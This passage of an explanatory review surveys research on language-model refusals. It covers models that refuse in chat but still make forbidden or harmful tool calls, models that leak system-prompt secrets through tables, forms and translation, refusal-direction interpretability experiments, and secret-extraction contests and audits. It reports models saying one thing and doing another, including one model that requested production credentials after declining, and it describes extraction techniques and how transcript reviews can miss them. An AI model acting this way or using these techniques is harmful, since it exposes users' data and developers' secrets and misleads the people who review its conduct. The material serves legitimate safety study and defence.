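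Claude's lead comes largely from using tools less. Under the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time. Avoiding tools protects the data, but a model that generally avoids them may be less useful to the business that deployed it.

GPT-5.2's refusals were the least reliable. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate for Claude was 7.2%.

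In some of these divergent runs, the model may have been reporting a blocked call rather than refusing. A third of all runs used software that blocked forbidden calls and sent back a denial. A model that has just had a call denied is likely to tell the user that it can't get the data, and Cartagena and Teixeira identified refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot". Their published rates imply roughly 1,000 divergent runs across all three prompts. Of these, 511 came from the two-thirds of runs with no blocking, so the third with blocking produced about half. The 511 are enough to establish that models do refuse and make a forbidden call in the same run, but the 219 and the 79.3% both include runs with blocking and probably overstate how often this happens without a denial.

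The threshold for a forbidden call was also low. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever the arguments. Only 3.8% of legitimate requests triggered the same rules, though the figure for DeepSeek V3.2 was 14.2%.

### Blocking calls without discouraging them

The blocking software checked each call against written rules and removed personal details from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, it reduced leaks on all six models, with reductions ranging from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM-4.7. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. No model's rate changed by more than 4.5 points, but the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 10 to 13 points.

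The design made a drop in attempts unlikely, because the models had no warning of the checks until one of their calls failed, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. To test for deterrence, a researcher would have to tell the model about the checks beforehand or count how often it tries again after a denial. The drop in leaks doesn't depend on deterring the model, because blocking acts on what the tool returns, whatever the model was inclined to do.

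A model may be more willing to make a tool call if it assumes that something else will stop it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to manipulate it and that it would not comply. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and requested four sets of production credentials. The access controls were on in that run and blocked the requests, but without them the tools would have returned the credentials. Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords to sort the failures and put 222 of Claude's 254 in this category, but they had no independent check on the sorting and call it exploratory.

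### Comparing chat refusals with tool calls

*Mind the GAP* scores the text and the tool calls from a single run, so it doesn't show what the model would have done with the same request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, gave each one to the model once in plain chat and once with tools available, and looked only at the requests the model had refused in chat. The 25% in the earlier worked example is a percentage of these refused requests.

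Command R 7B made unsafe tool calls for 10% of the requests it refused in chat, compared with 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 29% for Mistral-7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B. Larger models were not consistently safer, since Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the much smaller Command R 7B and Gemma 3 27B. Command R 7B's figure was low because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

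Explicit safety instructions narrowed the gap much more in some models than in others, as stricter privacy policies did in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Compared with a neutral prompt, the instructions reduced the gap from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B. Qwen3-14B still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

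Gupta and colleagues adapted the wording of the two versions of each request to their settings, and the versions with tools named the specific tools to use. Some of the gap may come from that more direct instruction. In *Mind the GAP*, however, naming the tool made a significant difference for only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, so wording alone probably doesn't account for all of the gap.

### A refusal and a call in the same turn

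Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, looked more closely at the tool call itself. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a single tool that fetches a web page and can't change anything. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page, which the model could read only by calling the tool. For comparison, they also asked the models to summarize the same page.

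The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summaries. For the harmful requests, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Together the seven models made 1,274 calls in response to harmful requests, and 33.6% of them came with a written refusal in the same turn. That share was zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, and 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

No blocking software was involved, so a denial message can't have prompted the refusals. The count is also fairly strict, because GPT-4o labelled the text and counted only objections on grounds such as harm or illegality, not remarks that the model was unable to open web pages. Tool calls with no accompanying text stayed in the denominator.

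Mistral-Nemo-12B often refused a harmful request while making a tool call, then gave a harmful answer once it had the page. It made 266 calls on harmful requests, and a judge rated the final answer harmful in 231 cases and acceptable in 35. About 124 of the calls came with a refusal. At most 35 of those refusals could have been followed by an acceptable answer, so at least 89, or 72%, came before a harmful one. Across the seven models, an average of 74.5% of calls on harmful requests led to a harmful answer, or 59.5% if only explicitly prohibited content counts.

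Training a model to refuse in prose can, however, also reduce its harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool. Calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 on Hermes-3 and 61.5 on Mistral-Nemo-12B, while all three models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls.

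The training worked less well on the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also made only 80.7% of the harmless ones, Qwen2.5-7B produced garbled calls, and two models stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The researchers used one training recipe and ran it once per model, so a better recipe might have worked better on some of them. For now, a developer can't assume that a model trained to refuse in chat will also refuse to make harmful tool calls.

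### How a transcript can mislead a reviewer

Companies often check an assistant by reading samples of its conversations, and the log may contain only the messages that the customer saw. A reviewer who read GPT-5.2's 266 refusals under the tool-encouraging prompt would have found nothing wrong with them. In 211 of those runs, the model also made forbidden tool calls, which would have been recorded in a separate log, if at all.

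The model writes its final message after the tool calls, but a sentence such as "I can't access that record" reads as if it decided not to look. In the web-page tests, the model could refuse alongside the call and then give a harmful answer later. A reviewer or automatic filter that stops at the first refusal would mark that conversation as safe.

Counting refusals can also mislead a company about which departments need attention. Legal scenarios accounted for 108 of the 219 divergent runs under the safety-reinforced prompt. Their references to privilege and confidentiality reliably triggered refusals, but the model made the tool calls anyway. A company that ranked its departments by how often the assistant refused improper requests might conclude that its legal department needed the least attention.

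Cartagena and Teixeira describe runs in which GPT-5.2 replaced personal details with placeholders in its message to the user but put the real values, such as dates of birth, in the arguments of a tool call. They don't say how often this happened. This behavior is the closest published match to the teapot assistant that refuses to reveal KETTLE15 in the chat but sends it to an outside mailing service.

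Reading the tool log alone can also mislead. A forbidden lookup followed by a refusal may leave the record inside the company, while a forbidden export sends it out, but the two look much alike in a count of violations. A log with no calls also doesn't prove that the model withheld anything. In the web-page tests, Mistral-7B made no call on 273 of the 296 harmful requests, and in 64.5% of those cases it gave a harmful answer using what it had learned in training.

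## Why a format request may be treated as less sensitive

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model may refuse to share information in prose but reveal it in a table. The five below lead to different expectations about which requests should leak information and what should prevent the leaks.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safety training covers fewer formats than the model can use | Leaks in formats the model writes well but has rarely seen paired with refusals. Adding such examples to training closes the gap. |
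| The request looks like harmless conversion of text already present | Leaks of text that is in the conversation, but not of knowledge from training. |
| The format leaves no place for a refusal | Leaks stop once the model has a way to decline. |
| Formatting takes up capacity | Weaker models and more complicated formats leak most. |
| Following the format competes with refusing | Firmer format instructions produce fewer refusals, and signs of refusal inside the model weaken. |

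More than one of these explanations can apply to the same leak, and a single result is often consistent with several. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the ideas about training coverage and competition as part of a general account of why safety training fails.

### Formats that safety training missed

A model learns to write JSON, YAML and program code from the huge amount of text in its initial training. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them ordinary conversation. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called the result mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's abilities extend to some inputs that its safety training doesn't cover.

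This would explain why Sahu and colleagues found that system prompts leaked far more through configuration files than through Morse code. A model can only leak in a format that it writes competently, and it's most likely to do so in a format where it has seen few refusals. Configuration files plausibly meet both conditions, while for a small model Morse code probably meets only the second.

Training experiments suggest that refusals sometimes carry over to a format that the training left out, although *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training in one format did not carry over to another. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals in multiple-choice form, it stopped answering new harmful questions in that form, as the coverage explanation predicts. But when Nawal and colleagues trained seven models only on refusals in prose, three of them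 then made far fewer harmful tool calls while still making the harmless ones.

The explanation is also hard for outsiders to test because companies rarely publish their safety-training examples. Researchers usually infer that training missed a format because the format leaks, which is circular. A better test would take a model with public training examples, count the refusals in each format among those examples, and check whether the formats with the fewest refusals leak most.

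### Requests that look like conversion

People often ask models to turn notes into a table or a table into a spreadsheet. Nearly all of these requests are harmless because the person asking already has the text. A model trained on many such exchanges may learn to assume that converting text reveals nothing new. That assumption is wrong when the person asking has not seen the text, as when a customer who has never seen KETTLE15 asks the teapot shop's assistant for a configuration summary.

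OpenAI's Model Spec contains a similar allowance for transforming text that the user supplies. According to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 edition let models transform restricted content, including hazardous information and sensitive personal data, but not sexual content involving minors, even if the user had supplied it. The October 2025 edition still marks converting an uploaded alumni directory as correct. OpenAI's list of changes for the August 2026 edition doesn't mention transforming supplied text, so the allowance has probably survived, though the list also refers to unspecified small changes.

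The allowance depends on who supplied the text, so a model that followed the specification perfectly would convert the alumni directory but not the shop's prompt. But models may not follow it perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the specification a "north star" toward which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems.

To apply the rule, a model has to track whose text it is converting. A request to reformat "the text above" may sound the same whichever part of the conversation it refers to. One could test whether a model makes this distinction by changing only the source of the text. In one version, the customer pastes a short price list into the chat, and in the other, the same list is in the shop's confidential instructions. In both, the customer then asks for the list as a table. If the assistant produced the table equally often in both versions, it would be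 treating conversion as harmless regardless of who owned the text.

The existing evidence is less direct. Sahu and colleagues reduced leaks by rewriting the system prompts, but a rule against converting protected content was only one of several changes. They also found wide variation between readable formats, which would make sense if some requests resembled ordinary office work more than others, but nobody rated the requests for this resemblance.

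The idea that models treat a format request as a conversion task can't explain leaks of hazardous knowledge. In a multiple-choice test, the model has to draw on its training to pick the correct answer.

### Formats with no room for a refusal

Some formats make refusal impossible. Suppose the teapot shop also does repairs, and its assistant fills in a triage form that accepts only three answers: "today", "this week" or "next month". A customer writes only that her teapot is broken. If the model could reply freely, it would give the three answers probabilities of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and would decline to judge with probability 0.80.

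The form has no box for declining. The software therefore sets that probability to zero and divides each of the others by their total, which is 0.20:

| Answer | Model's own probability | Calculation | Probability on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.12 | 0.12 ÷ 0.20 | 0.60 |
| This week | 0.05 | 0.05 ÷ 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Next month | 0.03 | 0.03 ÷ 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Decline | 0.80 | removed | 0 |

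In general, if pᵢ is the model's probability for an allowed answer i, the new probability is pᵢ ÷ Σpⱼ, where the sum runs over all the allowed answers. The proportions between the three answers stay the same, and "today" is still 2.4 times as likely as "this week". But the repair desk sees "today" at 60%, when the model had given it 12%. The form shows confidence that the model did not have. If the software passes on only the most likely answer, the desk sees "today" with no sign of doubt at all. (The table assumes that each answer is a single token. With longer answers, the software rescales at every token, which can change the proportions too.)

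In this example, the model declines when the customer's message is too vague to judge. The arithmetic would be the same if it were declining to reveal a secret. An 80% chance of refusing gives no protection once the software has removed the refusal from the list.

Even without such software, a format can interfere with a refusal by changing how the reply begins. Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, and the model is much more likely to go on to answer if its reply opens some other way. A JSON object opens with a brace and a multiple-choice answer opens with a letter, so both take the place of a refusal's usual opening words.

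In data from Epifantsev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals of open questions about hazardous knowledge with the word "I", compared with only 1.7% of its other replies. An instruction to reply with a single letter calls for a different first word from the one that starts almost all of these refusals.

The best support for this explanation is that when Chen and colleagues added a refusal option to their lists of harmful answers, it worked on five of six models. However, those models could already refuse in plain words, as could the models that leaked system prompts as configuration files. A missing refusal option can make refusal less likely, but it was not strictly necessary for any of those leaks.

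Tool calls are harder to explain if everything depends on the opening words. In the web-page tests by Nawal and colleagues, a third of the calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn, so in those cases the model had room to refuse but still made the call.

### The effort of formatting

Under the capacity explanation, producing a complicated format correctly takes some of a model's attention away from the content. A weaker model might then follow the layout but break a confidentiality rule. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) measured this kind of loss in the accuracy of answers to reasoning problems, but did not test refusals.

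Fan gave models 100 difficult competition math problems and asked for the solution in several ways. One prompt was just an instruction to think step by step. Another required a detailed JSON object with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and the final answer. A third required the same details in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of longer instructions.

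| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet 4.6 lost almost no accuracy. Haiku 4.5 started at nearly the same level but lost 36 percentage points, most of them because of the JSON rather than the longer instructions. On easy school problems, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. The loss therefore depends on both the model and the difficulty of the task.

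Part of the drop occurred because Haiku's JSON answers often ran past the maximum length and stopped before the solution was complete. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points after Fan raised the limit enough to prevent this, so length can't explain all of it. When the models could reason in prose before producing the JSON, Haiku rose from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o-mini from 37% to 57%.

In the most restrictive setting, GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answer as a tool call. Its accuracy fell to 10%, compared with 60% when it could write freely, because it filled in the arguments without first working through the problem. When the tool was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. If a model needs to weigh a request in text before refusing it, a forced tool call would prevent that too. It would then be hard to separate the effect of reduced capacity from the effect of having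 no room to refuse.

But this probably doesn't explain many of the leaks. Models leaked when copying a discount code into a configuration file, which is much easier than solving a competition problem, and when replying with a single letter, which takes less formatting than a sentence. The capacity explanation is more plausible for long schemas, where a confidentiality rule is one of dozens of things the model has to get right. To test it on refusals, a researcher could keep the secret and the layout the same and gradually add harmless fields. If capacity matters, the model should leak more as the form gets longer, and a stronger model should handle a longer form without leaking.

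### Competition between the format and the refusal

Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used the term "competing objectives" for failures in which these goals conflict and the model follows the wrong one. A request for a secret in a particular layout creates this conflict because the layout is a clear instruction that the model could easily follow.

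When a model answers a request it would normally refuse, its output doesn't show whether the tendency to refuse was outweighed or never activated, so some researchers have looked inside the model. A model processes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, its state is a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the activations for requests that the model refused and subtract the average for requests that it answered. The difference is a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing this direction from a model's activations suppressed refusals, while adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

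Cosine similarity measures how closely a set of activations lines up with the direction. If h is the activations and r is the direction, the similarity is (h · r) ÷ (|h| |r|). It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Epifantsev and colleagues found that requiring a letter as the answer nearly eliminated refusals on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test of hazardous knowledge. They also compared how similar the open and multiple-choice forms of each question were to the refusal direction. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, the similarity was about 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless requests scored about 0.03, so the hazardous questions looked almost harmless by this measure when they were multiple-choice.

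A set of plainly harmful requests scored about 0.34. Even the open questions fell well short of that, perhaps because most of them read like ordinary exam questions in biology or computing. A multiple-choice layout might have less effect on requests that the model refuses more firmly.

The two forms also differed in timing. Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, which translates the activations at each layer into a provisional guess at the next token. In open form, the word "I" gradually became more likely from about layer 11. In multiple-choice form, the correct letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of "I" stayed near zero throughout. Questions that the model usually refused in open form showed the same pattern as questions that it never refused.

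The researchers also varied the instructions. When the prompt contained the question and the options but did not demand a bare letter, the probability of "I" was around 0.5. Adding that demand reduced it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75, whether the demand came from the system prompt or the user. Merely describing the question as multiple choice left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. These results fit the competition explanation well, because only the instruction changed and the options stayed the same. They also fit the idea that the format controls how the reply begins.

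### A causal test with a modest effect

A lower similarity score doesn't prove that picking a letter suppresses refusal, because something else in the prompt could cause both. To test for a causal link, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. They then looked at what the model would say instead.

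The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little, so general damage to the model doesn't account for the result.

The effect is real but small. A probability of 0.05 is about a tenth of what Epifantsev and colleagues found without the demand for a letter, although the two experiments used different prompts. The correct letter was still far more likely. When the system prompt demanded a bare letter, switching off the heads did not restore "I".

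The increase may also have a simpler explanation. Probabilities add up to one, as in the triage form, so anything that makes the letters less likely raises the share of every other token. Switching off the heads that promote the letters could therefore raise "I" even if those heads never acted on refusal. Switching off random heads doesn't rule this out, because those heads weren't promoting the letters. One way to settle the question would be to check whether the activations also move back toward the refusal direction when the letter-promoting heads are off.

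The results for Qwen3-8B are weaker still. Its similarity scores were close to zero in both forms, differing only slightly in the expected direction, and switching off the corresponding heads did not restore refusal. Qwen3-8B refused in only about 1% of its open replies, which left 67 refused questions to analyse, while Llama-3.1-8B refused in 10%. The demand for a letter changed Qwen's behaviour in the same way as Llama's. The behavioural result therefore holds for both models, but the evidence for the internal account comes mainly from one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

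### The refusal signal when tools are available

Gupta and colleagues tested whether pressure to comply helped explain the gap they had found between chat refusals and tool calls, which ranged from 10% to 52% across their five models. Their 2,304 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, included versions with tools that pressured the model to comply. Pressure widened the gap by 14 percentage points on Qwen3-14B and 6 on Mistral-7B, but did not widen it on the other three models, so most of the gap existed without it.

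For each model, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests in chat. This direction was fairly close to the one that separates refused requests from answered ones. With tools available, the signal along the first direction was weaker on four of the five models. On all five, prompts that led to unsafe tool calls tended to have a weaker signal. When one of these prompts was compared with one that didn't lead to an unsafe call, its signal was weaker 76% to 86% of the time.

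Llama-3.1-70B's signal predicted unsafe calls better than any other model's, but the signal didn't weaken on average when tools were available. A signal can therefore help identify which requests will go wrong without explaining why tools make more of them go wrong.

The researchers tested how much the weakened signal matters by restoring it. They measured its strength when the model read a request in chat, then set it to the same value when the model read the version with tools. The table shows the effect on unsafe calls.

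| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) On four models, 66% to 87% of the unsafe calls remained. Gemma 3 27B, the apparent exception, had made few unsafe calls to begin with, and nearly all of its improvement came from not using the tools. Of the calls the five models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than what it does when it acts.

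Strengthening the signal further had the same drawback. On Qwen3-14B, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%.

The experiment provides limited evidence about causes for two reasons. The drop in the signal, like the gap itself, could come partly from the different wording of the tool versions. Also, removing the direction reduced refusals in chat on three models but increased them on Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B, so the direction doesn't simply control refusal. The result for Llama-3.1-70B warrants extra caution because its unsafe-call rate before the repair was 61%, about twice the 29% in the main experiment.

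### Recognising harm without refusing

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, partly addressed the wording problem by keeping the text of each harmful request the same and changing only the instructions and tools around it. They also left out requests that hinted at a specific tool. They tested eight open models, with reasoning modes turned off where possible.

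Telling a model that it was an agent, without giving it any tools, had little consistent effect on refusals. Models refused less often once they could see the tools, even though they were instructed to reply in prose. They refused even less often when instructed to call a tool.

| Model | Refusals in chat | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
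| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |

Between 23% and 62% of the total drop had already happened when the tools were visible but the reply was still in prose, so the need to fill in a structured message can't account for all of the effect. The middle column may also understate the harmful compliance a user would see, because the researchers counted only relevant tool calls there, not harmful answers in prose.

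In these figures, the smaller model in a family did not always lose more refusals. Llama-3.1-8B lost far more than Llama-3.1-70B, as the capacity explanation predicts, but Qwen3-32B lost more than Qwen3-8B, and Gemma-4-31B lost more than Gemma-4-12B.

Rodríguez and colleagues next tested whether the models failed to represent the requests as harmful. They computed a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in chat, then used it on the versions with tools. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it ranked them correctly 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, while chance would give 50%. The information about harmfulness was still present with tools, though the direction that best captured it differed from the one for chat.

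It took more apparent harm to produce a refusal with tools than in chat. The researchers took a harm reading for each request, which is the position of its activations along the harm direction, and compared requests with similar readings. In chat, models refused most harmful requests whatever the reading, but with tools, refusals were rare at low readings and became common only above a certain level. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools.

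This counts against any account in which the model simply fails to detect the harm. It is consistent with competition, because an available tool may push the model more strongly toward acting, so that only a strong harm signal leads it to refuse. It is also consistent with patchy safety training, if training linked harm to refusal mainly in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues say their experiments can't establish where in training the difference arises, so both explanations remain open.

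Their results also suggest caution about the weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues found. Adding tools moved activations about as much along randomly chosen directions as along the harm direction, so a drop along one direction may be part of a general shift caused by a long list of tools in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-70B, both teams found that the direction computed in chat had little in common with the one computed with tools, with similarities of 0.21 and 0.26. Gupta and colleagues may have seen no average drop on that model because they measured along the chat direction, which was largely no longer the relevant one once tools were added.

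Some of the difference between the chat and tool results could come from how each was counted. A judge model decided whether a chat reply was a refusal, while software checked for particular function calls in the versions with tools. Another limitation is that the detailed internal analysis applies less well to gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its components.

### More than one refusal direction

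These measurements all assume that a direction found with one set of refusals also represents other refusals. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using three models with up to 9 billion parameters. They computed separate directions for 11 categories of request that a model should decline or often declines, including hate speech, help with crimes, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information.

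The directions clearly differed. On Gemma-2-9B, two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled replies that a question was incomplete or a task was impossible.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions to a model's activations had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of internal features that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to particular kinds.

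Removing a direction was more selective. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. They still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, impossible or based on treating the model as human, so those refusals depended partly on something else.

Because of this selectivity, restoring one signal in tool calls may leave out other components of refusal, which Gupta and colleagues mention as a possible reason why so many unsafe calls remained. The selectivity also matters for confidential information, because none of the 11 categories is specifically about keeping a developer's secret, and the directions in the WMDP and tool-call studies come from harmful requests. KETTLE15 is harmless, so a refusal to reveal it may depend on different features, perhaps ones that represent who wrote an instruction or who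 is asking. However, Rodríguez and colleagues found similar patterns in a smaller test on disclosures of private information. A similar experiment on developers' secrets would have to compute a direction from refusals to reveal harmless text, then check whether a request for a table weakens it.

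## Secret-keeping contests and large model audits

Most of the tests described so far put a fixed set of requests to each model and counted the failures. Someone who wants a discount code from a shop's assistant, however, can read each refusal, change the request and try again. A secret-keeping contest measures how well a model resists these repeated attempts. The organisers put a secret string in a system prompt, tell the model to protect it, and invite people or programs to extract it.

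A model that resists a fixed set of attacks can do much worse against people who adapt. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on a fixed set of attempts to obtain a password, and it followed its instructions 99% of the time. They also paid 127 people to attack models and refine their attempts as they went. Against GPT-5-Mini, these testers succeeded on 36.2% of 271 tasks, averaging about 33 attempts per task.

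The comparison isn't exact, because the testers' tasks also included rules unrelated to secrets, such as a ban on certain words. But each attempt succeeded only about 1.5% of the time, which would look like near-perfect protection in a fixed test. At that rate, 33 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 39% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could account for much of the result. Extra training on conflicting instructions then cut the testers' success rate to 11.7%. The model scored 99% on the fixed password test both before and after this training, so that test could not have detected the improvement.

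Success in a contest is also easy to verify. The organisers know the secret and can check for an exact match, so nobody has to judge whether a paraphrase counts as a leak. The check also rejects any code that the model makes up. A lucky guess is very unlikely, because there are about 57 billion possible strings of six case-sensitive letters and digits.

### The 2024 SaTML competition

The 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) hosted a secret-keeping contest with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B. Both are now far behind the strongest models, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The defences are more relevant, because teams could protect the secret with software as well as instructions.

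*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with two phases. In the defence phase, teams wrote instructions for the system prompt and could add two filters, a short program and a language model, which each inspected and altered the model's replies. The organisers checked that each protected model could still answer ordinary questions, and they accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

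In the attack phase, teams tried to extract the secrets behind one another's defences. They could practise freely against each defence while it held random secrets. In the scored part, each defence had one fixed secret, and teams lost points for every additional conversation and had ten guesses each per defence.

The attackers held 137,063 conversations, of which 5,461, or 4%, led to a correct secret. Of the 65 attacking teams, 30 extracted nothing. Yet all 44 defences failed at least once, which the 4% figure alone does not show.

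All three winning teams used decoys, which are false secrets planted in the prompt in the hope that the model will reveal one of them instead. The teapot shop could do this by adding KETTLE40, a code that gives no discount. The teams combined decoys with other layers:

- Team Hestia used a program to remove the real secret, the decoys and close copies of either. The program also put the whole reply in capitals, which hid part of the secret because its capitalisation mattered. A language model then restored normal capitalisation.
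- Team RSLLM warned the model against particular formats, including JSON, and also altered capitalisation and filtered out common variations of the secret.
- Team WreckTheLine described disclosure as harmful, to draw on the model's safety training, and filtered out encoded copies of the secret as well as exact ones.

These layers stopped most opponents but not all. According to the organisers' results notice, *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024), other teams broke Hestia's two defences three times. Five teams broke RSLLM's best defence and six broke WreckTheLine's. WreckTheLine won the attack ranking by breaking every defence except its own, so it was responsible for two of the three breaks of Hestia's defences.

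RSLLM's defence included a rule against disclosing the secret in JSON, but five teams still broke the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues don't sort the successful conversations by format, so the contest results don't show whether any of those teams got the secret in a structured reply.

GPT-3.5 was the more capable model and followed instructions better, but six of the seven best defences ran on Llama-2. Hestia's members thought that GPT-3.5, once persuaded to cooperate, could disguise the secret well enough to get past a filter, while Llama-2 usually made only small changes that a filter could catch. Their explanation fits the idea that a model leaks a secret only in forms it can write competently.

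The contest was also unusually favourable to filters, because the defenders knew the exact six characters to look for. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be harder when protecting something like other clients' data, which a program can't recognise by searching for one short string. They also warn that filters can leak information, because a reply may change noticeably when it contains the real secret.

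### The NEVAN audit

The SaTML contest tested 44 defences on two models. In their NEVAN audit, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues instead tested a single system prompt, with no filters, on 363 models. They took the models from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026. The prompt contained one invented secret and told the model never to reveal it in any form, including through translation or games.

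A researcher steered the tester, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Software between the agent and the models reported whether each attempt had worked but hid the secret, so the agent couldn't carry the answer from one model to the next.

The agent obtained the secret from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio or were no longer available. Of the 346 that could reply in text, 86% disclosed the secret and 50 did not. The agent also obtained it from four models released after the researchers had fixed the list, for a total of 300.

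For most of the catalogue, the audit resembled a fixed test more than a contest with an adaptive opponent. Techniques prepared in advance extracted 234 of the 296 secrets. The agent obtained another 59 in about five and a half hours of unattended work by trying variations it devised itself. It obtained two more with techniques it found in published research. After the researcher began steering it through the most resistant models, it obtained only one more.

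The table groups the 300 disclosures by the kind of request that first worked on each model.

| Kind of request | First disclosures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, localisation or paraphrase involving another language | 170 | 57% |
| Paraphrase in English | 67 | 22% |
| Filling in a form or making a tool call | 24 | 8% |
| Markup, tagged text or a change of layout | 25 | 8% |
| Other, such as role-play or a claim of authority | 14 | 5% |

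On a narrow count, structured formats account for 24 first disclosures, 21 through a form and 3 through a tool call. Including markup, tagged text and changes of layout raises the total to 49. Requests involving another language account for more than three times that many, so a developer who fixed only the format weakness would leave others open.

Requests for the model to translate, paraphrase or reformat its instructions produced 243 of the 300 first disclosures. This fits the explanation that models treat converting existing text as harmless, whether the result is a table or a paragraph of French. The support is weak, however, because some of these requests were tried first on every model.

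The 82% counts every catalogue entry equally, whether it is a popular assistant or an obscure role-play model, so it does not describe the models people use most. GPT-4o has four entries, one for each listed version, and all four disclosed the secret. Some other entries are services that pass each request on to another model.

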